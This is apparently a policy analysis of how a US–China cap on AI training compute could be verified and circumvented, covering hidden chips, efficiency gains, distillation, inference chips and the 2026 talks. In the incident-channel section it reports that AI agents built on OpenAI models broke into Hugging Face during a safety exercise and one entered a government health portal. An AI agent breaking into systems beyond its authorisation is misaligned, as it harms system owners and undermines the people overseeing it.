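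Electricity records can point to sites that satellites overlook, if the local power company cooperates, because data centres run day and night while most commercial buildings use less power at night. Cryptocurrency mines, aluminium smelters and paper mills also run around the clock, and Scher and colleagues suggest visiting all the smelters to check that none is a data centre. Somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, but millions of ordinary businesses use about that much too.

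Sales records can help find groups of chips of any size, since someone had to buy the chips, but they are less reliable for small groups bought second-hand or from smugglers. Police can investigate the black market, including by posing as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips. Foreign inspectors cannot do this, so they would have to trust the host country's police, whose own government may be hiding the chips.

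People who work at a secret site may report it. Suppose a large site employs 300 people and each has a one in 200 chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 78 per cent (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰). At a small site with ten employees, it is 5 per cent. The Soviet biological programme employed tens of thousands of people and stayed largely secret for more than 15 years, which suggests that these estimates are too high for a state that watches its employees closely.

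These methods only produce suspicions, which inspectors then have to check. Inspectors who get inside a building will recognize racks of AI chips at once, so a suspected data centre is much easier to inspect than a suspected germ-weapons laboratory. The difficulty is getting in quickly. The record of the Chemical Weapons Convention is discouraging, because no government has ever requested a challenge inspection under it.

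Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if the limit on training compute were lowered, the first part of the agreement to fail would be finding hidden chips. They judge that sites with 10,000 chips or more are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. They do not rule out that a state could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think one near 100,000 would be hard to conceal.

The danger would be greatest in the first years. If monitors at the factories kept new chips out of secret sites, the hidden stock could not grow, and most AI chips are in use for only a few years. Scher and colleagues argue that the hidden chips' share of the world's total is irrelevant, in reply to people who say governments could ignore the old chips because they would soon be a tiny share of it. If the total grew from 10 million to 100 million chips, 100,000 hidden chips would fall from 1 per cent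 of it to 0.1 per cent but would still finish the same training run in a month.

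## How AI capability can grow under a training-compute limit

Even if inspectors could find every AI chip and measure every training run, a developer could stay under the limit and still build more capable systems each year, because training compute is only one of the things that make AI capable.

| Route | Why a cap on training compute misses it | Proposed reply |
|---|---|---|
| Better training methods | The same number of FLOP yields a better model | Lower the cap over time, or restrict research |
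| More computation when the model runs | The cap counts only training | Monitor inference |
| Copying a stronger model's answers | The copy's total leaves out the stronger model's training | Hide the model's reasoning and block suspicious customers |
| Building on released models | Someone else has already done most of the training | Count the original training, or cap modifications |
| AI systems that do AI research | They run on inference compute | Make developers wait before using a new model this way |
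| Wider military use of existing models | It needs little or no new training | None in most proposals |

### How fast training methods improve

*Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. It rises when researchers find better model designs, better training data or better ways to use that data. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, collects estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

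| Fall in compute needed, per year | What the researchers compared | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 times (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | How well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next word of a text | The statistical range runs from about 2 to 5, and the data end before reasoning models |
| About 6 times (Epoch AI, 2025) | Scores on many tests, combined into one scale | Few models have both known compute and comparable scores |
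| 16 to 60 times (Scher, 2025) | The compute that later models needed to match the scores of earlier ones | Some later models learned from the answers of stronger ones |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lowest measures progress in predicting text, a narrow skill, so it may miss improvements that help a model solve problems. The highest measures how little compute a developer needs to match what an existing model can do, which is easier than doing it first. That estimate comes from a quick analysis by one of the researchers who drafted the MIRI treaty, and it probably counts some gains from copying as gains in efficiency.

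Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design that nearly all large language models now use, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That is almost two years of progress at the slowest rate, and nobody could have planned for it in a treaty's timetable.

### Lowering the cap

To hold capability constant, a cap must fall as fast as efficiency rises. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP must fall to 10²⁵ ÷ r³ after three years. The fourth column below shows when 16 H100s, the largest group that the MIRI draft leaves unregistered, could match a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today. Such a group performs about 2×10²³ FLOP a year.

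| Efficiency gain per year | Cap after three years | Time for one H100 to reach that cap | Years until a one-year run on 16 H100s is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7×10²³ | 29 years | 3.6 |
| 6 times | 4.6×10²² | 3.7 years | 2.2 |
| 16 times | 2.4×10²¹ | 71 days | 1.4 |
| 60 times | 4.6×10¹⁹ | 32 hours | 1.0 |

The training run takes another year, so the small group would finish about two years from now even at a rate of 60 times a year. At the slowest rate, governments would have to lower the cap to roughly the training compute of GPT-3, a model from 2020. At the fastest rate, one chip would reach the cap in a day and a half.

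The chip threshold for registration would also have to fall. If efficiency triples each year, a rule that starts at 16 chips would have to cover groups of more than five after one year and every chip after three. Barnett expects compute limits to become unworkable at some point if efficiency keeps improving, for instance once one consumer graphics card can train a dangerous model.

Distributed training would bring that point closer. If developers learned to train one large model across many small groups of chips, each group could look lawful on its own even though using them together would break the MIRI draft's rules. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unregistered groups or asking internet providers to look for the traffic between them. A competent developer might disguise that traffic.

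The parties would also have to agree on the rate. After three years, caps based on rates of 3 and 6 times a year would differ by a factor of eight, and each government could choose the estimate that suited it, as both sides did with earthquake statistics in the test-ban talks. So far, experts have mostly discussed raising thresholds rather than lowering them. Ansari reports a recommendation to raise the European Union's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, since frontier developers now train far above the current level. A higher threshold makes sense if the law is meant to single out the few largest models, but raising a cap meant to hold capability constant would defeat its purpose.

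Efficiency might improve more slowly under a compute limit, because research on efficiency also uses compute. Developers test a new method by training trial models of increasing size, and the limit would prohibit the largest trials. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found in 2025 that most of the measured efficiency gain since 2012 came from two changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. If that is typical, a developer confined to small runs would gain less than the historical rates suggest. Gains from copying ever stronger models would also fade if nobody were training them.

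A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would still leave room for a lot of research. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a trial run of 10²³ FLOP every 42 minutes. Developers also keep experimenting when their largest runs stop. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said smaller experiments would continue and make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Nobody has measured how much a long-lasting cap would slow efficiency gains.

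### Restricting research

The MIRI draft would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify, so that the cap does not become obsolete. Developers could still improve specialized systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think that a compute limit alone would let capability grow through better methods. Barnett thinks governments would need some restriction of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months.

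In the middle range, where the draft allows training with permission, inspectors could require methods from an approved list and treat an unfamiliar method in a declared run as evidence of forbidden research. This is fairly practical because the inspectors are already at the site, but a state that made a discovery could keep it out of the runs they watch.

The other way is to track the researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to this work. Governments would interview them, protect those who report violations and use their own intelligence services. If a secret programme hired 200 well-known researchers, their absence from universities and companies would be noticeable. But researchers can lie in interviews or move to a country outside the agreement, and a state that already employs such researchers on secret projects would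 not have to recruit anyone.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes a more direct method called Whole-Lab Inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. This needs no new technology and would detect much more than counting chips would. But each government would also learn the other's software weaknesses, unreleased plans and best methods, including the improvements the treaty was meant to suppress. The proposal is therefore a severe case of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

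Research restrictions also share a problem with bans based on purpose, which is that inspectors would have to decide what the research was for. A technique that lets a hospital run a model with less compute may also reduce the compute needed to train a more capable one. Scientists would probably avoid lawful work that looked suspicious. Scher and colleagues add that a different kind of AI that did not depend on large amounts of compute could fall outside the cap altogether.

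### More computation after training

A developer can also have a finished model use more computation on each question. A *reasoning model* writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, and a developer can have it try the same question many times and keep the best answer. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Reasoning models routinely produce tens of thousands of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) per request, according to AI Central's *Tools For The Job*, while earlier chatbots seldom wrote more than a few hundred.

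The extra computation is small beside a training run. Producing a token takes about two operations for each weight the model uses, and DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights at a time. An answer of 50,000 tokens therefore needs

2 × 37 billion × 50,000 ≈ 3.7×10¹⁵ FLOP

A thousand attempts at the same question would take 3.7×10¹⁸ FLOP, about a millionth of the compute DeepSeek used to train the model. But each new question takes that much again, so after about 800,000 questions the developer would have used as much compute on inference as on training. Inference is therefore a good substitute for training for a few important, hard problems, such as finding a weakness in a rival's computer network, but a poor one for serving millions of customers.

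Extra attempts also help only if there is a way to recognize the right answer. A program can test computer code and check a formal proof, but nobody can quickly check a thousand military strategies. The returns from extra computation diminish too. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5 per cent using 172 times as much computation.

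*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of rules for finished models, suggests that repeated attempts and longer reasoning could let a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP do what would otherwise require one trained with 10²⁶. The hundredfold ratio is illustrative, and the real one must vary a lot between tasks. Ansari finds that neither the European Union's compute threshold nor the revoked American one imposed any requirements on inference.

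*Reinforcement learning* combines training and inference. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into R1 took about 147,000 hours of chip time, compared with 2.8 million hours to train V3. This 5 per cent increase in chip time raised the model's score on a difficult American school mathematics contest from 39 to 80 per cent.

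A well-written cap would count reinforcement learning toward a model's total, but this stage still lets a developer get much more capability from a small part of the allowance. It also complicates inspection, because the chips spend most of their time generating attempts, which is inference. Monitors that use power use or network traffic to distinguish training from inference would detect a mixture of the two.

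### Monitoring inference

Ansari examines 20 ways of governing models in use, such as recording requests, confirming which model a data centre is running and cutting off customers. Large companies already use the basic technology for 15 of them. He rates none as adequate against a state that runs the model itself and wants to deceive inspectors. A person who can retrain a model can also remove its built-in safeguards, though checks by the company that hosts it may still work. The ratings involve some judgement. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five and differed by one point on the other two.

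Inspectors would have to watch many more places under an inference limit than under a training limit. Barnett notes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A group of 16 chips that inspectors could ignore under a training limit is one they would have to find under an inference limit. They would also need to know something about what people ask their models, which intrudes on ordinary users far more than counting chips does. A customer could spread a forbidden project over many accounts so that no single request looked unusual.

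If the chips could prove they were running only approved models, inspectors would not have to read the requests. That would protect privacy better, but it requires secure chip features that are still years away.

Barnett would rather prevent anyone from training dangerous models, as would Scher and colleagues, because inference would need close monitoring only if such models existed. The weights of the largest openly released models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, so a government that deleted all its copies could not prove to a rival that it had done so.

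### Copying and reusing stronger models

In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. The copy is usually weaker than the original but costs much less. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models. It made them by training existing models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. The largest ones did better on mathematics than a small reasoning model OpenAI was selling at the time.

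A rough calculation shows how little compute this needs. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and a model with 32 billion weights went through them twice, the training took

6 × 32 billion × 8 billion ≈ 1.5×10²¹ FLOP

This is well below 10²² FLOP, the threshold at which the MIRI draft starts requiring permission. Since the draft allows existing models to stay in use, a developer could lawfully use one of them to train a small model.

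Companies have accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis from December 2026, summarizes Anthropic's disclosures. In February, Anthropic reported 16 million suspicious exchanges with its Claude models, about 13 million of them from the Chinese company MiniMax. In September, it attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. The campaigns concentrated on programming and long tasks. These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

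Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to identify customers who are collecting answers to train other models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers now obtain 90 to 99 per cent less data. But resellers in China offer access through foreign accounts, and some sell their users' conversations as training data. A programming assistant also has to show the customer the code it writes and the tools it uses, so a competitor can learn from these without seeing the reasoning.

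If a limit bound every developer, distillation would matter less over time. It spreads the best existing abilities to other developers but does little to advance the frontier, so they would run out of new abilities to copy. The cap would then hold back the leader while followers caught up. That could be acceptable if the aim were to prevent AI much more capable than people, but not if a government wanted to keep its lead.

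Developers can also start from someone else's weights. Ansari's study lists three ways to do this and stay below a training threshold: fine-tuning a released model, reusing parts of one and enlarging one. Under European guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies another's model counts as a new provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original's training compute. Adding the original training compute to the modified model's total would close most of this gap for declared projects. The MIRI draft instead caps modifications of older models at 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on V3 would have come close to that cap or exceeded it, depending on how efficiently the chips ran. The distillation in the example above would have used less than 2 per cent of the cap.

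Neither rule can recall weights that are already public. Anyone with a few chips can run and modify those weights, and inspectors would have little reason to look at such a small site.

### AI systems that do AI research

A model that writes code and runs experiments can help build its successor, and it can look for more efficient training methods without that search counting as a training run. In June 2026 Anthropic warned in a report that AI systems might be able to design and train their successors within two years (Fudan University, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?*, 2026). The Fudan article adds that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing a few days earlier. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter saying that these companies were close to automating their research completely, according to the IFP, an American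 policy institute. The signatories know the work firsthand, but their claim is a forecast rather than a measurement.

AI systems that can do AI research could weaken a compute cap by speeding up efficiency gains. How much they weaken it depends on whether research is short of ideas or of experiments. In the two-goods model, this means how well extra researchers can replace extra compute. Under a cap, a million copies of a good programmer could refine thousands of small experiments a day, but they could not find out how a method behaves in a training run larger than the cap allows. Restrictions on human researchers would achieve little if models did the research, because inspectors could not detect a secret project by interviewing its staff or noticing that scientists had left their universities.

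Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has begun waiting 14 days before it uses a new leading model to help build the next one, and that Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. If companies produced a new generation every six months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 8 per cent and a 90-day wait by at most half. Someone would also have to check that employees were not using the model early. The checker would need access to the company's internal records, because the model would be running on the same chips as customers' requests.

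AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers a blunter temporary measure, requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. This would stop training and internal AI research while it lasted. But outside customers could still use the models for AI research, and many more chips would be available to serve them.

### Military use of existing models

Armed forces can gain a great deal from existing AI models without training better ones. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In December it opened GenAI.mil, a service for about three million military and civilian staff, starting with Google's Gemini. Reuters reported that in 2025 a Chinese state arms company presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's model.

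These projects mostly involve connecting a model to military data, testing it and teaching people to use it. A training cap would not restrict this work and might make it cheaper, because stopping large training runs would free up chips and engineers. Effort could shift from training to these projects, as naval budgets shifted from battleships to cruisers. The MIRI draft allows this shift because its purpose is to prevent superintelligence. A treaty meant to preserve the military balance would need to limit the weapons and systems that armies build with the models, and inspectors would find those much harder to distinguish from civilian software.

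### What the chip export controls show

No country has yet operated under a verified limit on training compute. The nearest test is the American ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022. The historian Chris Miller, cited in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right*, says the National Security Council had concluded that such chips would drive progress in AI.

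Nvidia was the first to respond to the 2022 rules, which covered chips that combined high speed with very fast connections to other chips. It slowed the connections and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. The United States restricted those chips too a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the H100's peak arithmetic speed but faster memory, which makes it good at inference. The United States blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer. In December it also agreed to sales of the much faster H200.

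DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Its engineers activated only a small part of the model for each token, did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and wrote their own software to work around the slow connections between chips. The scarcity of chips probably encouraged this work, but American developers also wanted cheaper training, and they had more compute for experiments. According to ChinaTalk, there is little reason to think that developers with few chips discover efficient methods faster than those with many.

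ChinaTalk estimates that the best Chinese models are six to seven months behind the best American ones, by date of public release. The real gap may be about two months longer, since American companies often use new models internally before releasing them. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones. The IFP estimates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation reduces that lead by about half.

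The figure of 13 months agrees with a simple calculation. If the compute of leading models grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, the two together grow twelvefold, and a developer needs log 16 ÷ log 12 = 1.1 years to make up a factor of 16. If a cap froze everyone's compute, only efficiency would keep growing, and making up the same factor would take 2.5 years at threefold growth a year or 1.5 years at sixfold. A cut in compute therefore causes a longer delay when it applies to everyone, but still only a few years unless the cap keeps falling.

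Three other things make it hard to read the result as the effect of scarcity:

- **Stockpiles.** DeepSeek's parent company had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips before the controls began, and Chinese companies could buy H800s legally for several months in 2023.
- **Smuggling and renting.** *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips, cites an estimate that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. At $31,000 each that is about 32,000 chips, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. In October 2026 American police arrested the owner of a California company accused of sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Chinese developers also rent chips abroad.
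- **A moving leader.** American companies kept producing stronger models for Chinese ones to learn from. A treaty that bound both countries would remove most of that help.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model of a pause to show how much a follower could depend on the leader's progress. In the model, a follower six months behind gets 81 per cent of its early progress from the leader, so if the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. Gan chose the inputs to fit a scenario, so the 81 per cent follows from those choices and is not a measurement.

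Export controls also lacked the verification that a treaty would have. As Ansari points out, they depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, and they provide no means of doing so. The controls probably slowed Chinese developers. But enforcement was imperfect, and those developers stayed less than a year behind despite a sixteenfold disadvantage in compute.

### Chips that cannot train

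In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed building the limit into the hardware. Factories would stop making chips suitable for training and produce only chips that run existing, approved models. As the old chips went out of service, the world would lose its ability to train new frontier models. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus that they imagine a pause of about ten years, which the United States and China would both have to join.

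The design relies on a difference between inference and training. Inference only runs the model forwards. Training also works backwards through the model to find out how each weight contributed to an error, which requires the chip to store many intermediate results.

The strictest version fixes the weights in the silicon. The company Taalas already makes such a chip, the HC1, which runs one small model. AI Central reports that a new model requires changes to only two of the chip's roughly 100 metal layers, and that Taalas claims it can ship cards about two months after receiving the weights. The chip accepts small add-ons that adjust the model's behaviour, but nobody can retrain the model itself. Inspectors would check that the factory was printing an approved model, and would then largely not need to track where the chips went.

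Other inference chips offer a weaker barrier to training. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) explains that producing tokens takes little arithmetic and a lot of memory, while today's graphics chips have the opposite balance. A chip built to produce tokens would therefore train slowly. But reading a long question takes the same dense arithmetic as training, and several systems from 2026 still use ordinary graphics chips for that step. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists a few current chips for inference alone and several for both training and inference, such as Google's newest and Amazon's Trainium. It classes the very large Cerebras chip as a training chip, although Cerebras and AMD now use it to produce tokens.

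A state can still train AI models on chips that are bad at training if it has enough of them. An H20 has 15 per cent of an H100's speed, but about 215,000 H20s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A rule would have to define "unsuited to training", and manufacturers would design chips right up to the limit of that definition, as Nvidia did with the H800 and navies did with the 10,000-ton cruiser.

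The proposal does address a problem that a plain training cap leaves open. If factories keep making ordinary chips during a pause, each country's ability to break out grows every month. In Gan's model, the time a follower would need to reach the frozen frontier falls over two years from 12 months to less than six, which leaves the leader less time to respond. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) similarly argues that a single company can partly catch up after a pause because compute has grown in the meantime. If new chips could not train models, making more of them would not add to a country's ability to break out.

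Cheap, fast chips for existing models would add to the inference route by letting states make more attempts at hard problems and put AI into more weapons. The chips could also produce unlimited examples for distillation or reinforcement learning, while a small number of old chips did the training. Holliday says the plan would prevent AI from improving itself by training new models. Existing models could still work on more efficient methods.

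Gains in training efficiency are the weak point of a ten-year pause because they reduce the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model. Fithian says that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, which is very hard to hide. If a dangerous model needed 1,000 times as much compute as Astra, training it today would take 100 million such chips for the same period. If efficiency improved 3 times a year, it would take about 3.7 million chips after three years and only 1,700 after ten. If efficiency improved 6 times a year, two chips would be enough after ten years. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, the researchers acknowledge this problem and make the length of the pause depend on how fast training becomes more efficient.

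There are few chip factories, and inspecting them is less intrusive than reading a company's messages. Until the old chips were gone, inspectors would still have to count them and carry out all the checks on declared data centres. The researchers also warn that companies with approved models could become protected monopolists. They suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could use training chips openly. Those sites would need inspectors too, and a host government could seize the chips there.

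### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders reply that much of this criticism expects too much of compute thresholds. Regulators can use a threshold as a first filter to decide which models to examine, then test what those models can do. Ansari's study accepts thresholds on these terms. Regulators can calculate training compute with little effort before a run begins. The filter can also miss some models without disastrous results if regulators have another way to reach them. The European Union, for example, can classify a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

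New dangers are also likely to appear first in the largest training runs. A better method helps a developer with 100,000 chips as well as one with 100, so the most capable models will usually come from large runs. A compute filter that catches these runs can give governments some months of warning before smaller developers catch up. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 each year, an ability that first appears in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP comes within reach of a 10²⁵ FLOP run after about two years. If they cut it by a factor of 16 each year, this takes about ten months.

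This defence works better for a reporting law than for a treaty ban. A model that slips below a reporting threshold escapes an examination, but a ban permits everything below its threshold and gives rivals no right to examine it. *AI breakout time*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would set the limit by how long a skilled team with existing models and chips would need to build something dangerous. This measure resembles the one-year breakout time behind the 2015 Iran agreement and would account for efficiency and AI research as well as compute. But inspectors in Iran could weigh uranium and count centrifuges, whereas nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs or can measure how good a rival's secret methods are.

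## The dispute over a US–China limit on AI in 2026

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to the American side, they had also agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions. They had not agreed to limit training compute, and people in both countries disagreed about whether a limit was desirable.

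### Calls to slow down, July to September

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached before the 2026 talks. The Geneva talks did not continue under Biden's successor.

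On 28 July 2026 AI company employees published their letter on automated research, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures that day, including those of chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found the same view among company heads.

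Fortune (2026) called the letter's wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of the political climate. Anthropic had recently suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had restricted the release of a model after officials examined it.

On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right. The broadcaster ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied a few days later that the industry did not need to slow down together. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he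 wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Anthropic, Amodei's company, also wants the United States to stay ahead. In an essay about 2028, it argues that democracies must lead in AI, that computing power is the most important ingredient, and that Americans should not make it easier for China to catch up.

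### Two summits and an incident channel

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, led the American side in the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported on the talks in advance. Xi then visited Washington, and both governments published the results on 25 and 26 September. The two texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. They set up a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in November. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, but the Chinese text calls it AI.

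According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, neither text explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents (AI programs that act on their own) built with OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health portal. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American international broadcaster, that such break-ins were a likely trigger for using the channel. He added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need a common threshold for passing the reports on.

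In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said they should have no illusions about their differences. Six days later, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

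Xi called there for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and said that it must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed, more specifically, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the same day, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported no details of their content or timing.

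Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the new dialogue. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session in November, so the presidents' conversation may have been the promised exchange.

Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Britain takes over the G20 presidency there, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the members to adopt an AI safety "pact" in Manchester in November 2027. He would need American and Chinese consent. According to the Greek news site Enikos, relaying a report by Politico, he will probably begin with private talks in Miami rather than a public proposal.

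| Step in 2026 | What it limits | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing. It asks for tools that could support a limit | It asks for research on this |
| Amodei's essay, September | Nothing yet. It proposes coordinating the pace | Outside evaluators in companies that volunteer |
| US–China dialogue, September | Nothing | No provision |
| Incident channel, September | Nothing | No provision |
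| American chip rule, November | Chinese access to American chips | American enforcement, without Chinese consent |
| Human control of military decisions, November | Major operations started by AI alone | No provision, and no published text |
| "Joint guardrails", November | Unknown | Unknown |

The understanding on military decisions is the only item in the table that would restrict both governments' use of AI. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it or which operations count as major, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death") asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm every strike. Even if every strike needed confirmation, an officer who confirmed 200 targets in an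 hour would have 18 seconds for each. The army could truthfully say that a human had approved them all, and satellite images could not show whether the officer had thought about any of them.

### Daley's feedback argument

A limit on training runs would at least give inspectors something to measure. Mark Daley, whose essay on the lessons of the test-ban talks came out that August, thinks measurement could still fail because verification problems make one another worse.

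He describes a specific agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute on the chips it covered. They could then carry out the run, however large, as long as it was monitored. AI companies and the owners of large data centres would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A joint technical office would compare these records with the list of chips and other evidence, and could ask to visit if it found a discrepancy. The parties would decide beforehand what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

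If the threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP, a Chinese data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of that size in just under three days. Hourly readings of the site's electricity use would show the run as a long stretch of steady, high power, but they would also show American analysts when every other project there, including any military ones, began, stopped or broke down. The Chinese government might therefore agree to release only monthly averages. But three days of training would raise the monthly average by no more than a tenth of the site's capacity, and a busy week of customer requests could do the same.

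Daley sees the loop beginning here. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival unsure whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital use that doubt to demand stronger proof. Providing it requires more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying.

Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because a program that can find a hidden training run in monthly averages can probably find other secrets in them too. The government handing over the data also has to consider what a rival's future programs might extract from old records.

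The loop is plausible, but negotiators have avoided it before. Better satellites reduced the demand for access before the 1972 missile agreement, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in 1987 even though American fears of spying had narrowed its inspections. Daley could reply that a missile base has one purpose, while a large data centre may handle commercial, intelligence and military work on the same chips. Nobody has tried to negotiate access to such a data centre, so his argument remains a prediction.

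Daley proposes two ways to slow the loop. The first, which he calls *filterability*, is that monitoring equipment should reveal whether a run complied and as little else as possible, and the inspected country should be able to check what information left the building. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce such leaks in six limited tasks, but not against a government determined to extract more. The second is for specialists from both sides to test ways of cheating under assumptions agreed in advance, so that an opponent of the treaty can't produce a new hypothetical method each time the negotiators get close to agreement. Daley thinks AI specialists would have to work in much shorter cycles than the seismologists who prepared the way for the 1996 test ban.

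### Declaring large runs instead of capping them

The agreement Daley describes would provide warning but wouldn't restrain development. He calls that a weaker bargain than a cap on capability, but it has some advantages when effort can shift to work the cap doesn't cover.

A developer that wants a model above a cap has to get around the cap or give up the model. Under a declaration rule, it can train the model and accept the disclosure, so it has less reason to spend money on substitutes. Lowering the threshold to keep up with better training methods would also be easier, because it would add paperwork and monitoring but wouldn't force anyone to abandon a project. Because the rule isn't meant to limit anyone's total capability, growth through other routes doesn't by itself defeat it.

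A run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s takes about 145 days, so a declaration on the first day would give a rival nearly five months' warning before the model was finished.

Displacement would still gradually make the warning less useful, because better methods and more computation spent running models would add abilities without a training run that anyone had to declare. Daley therefore treats training compute as an adequate warning sign for now, and expects the parties to change what they monitor as the technology changes. Another problem is that any run a government hides is likely to be the one its rival most wants to know about.

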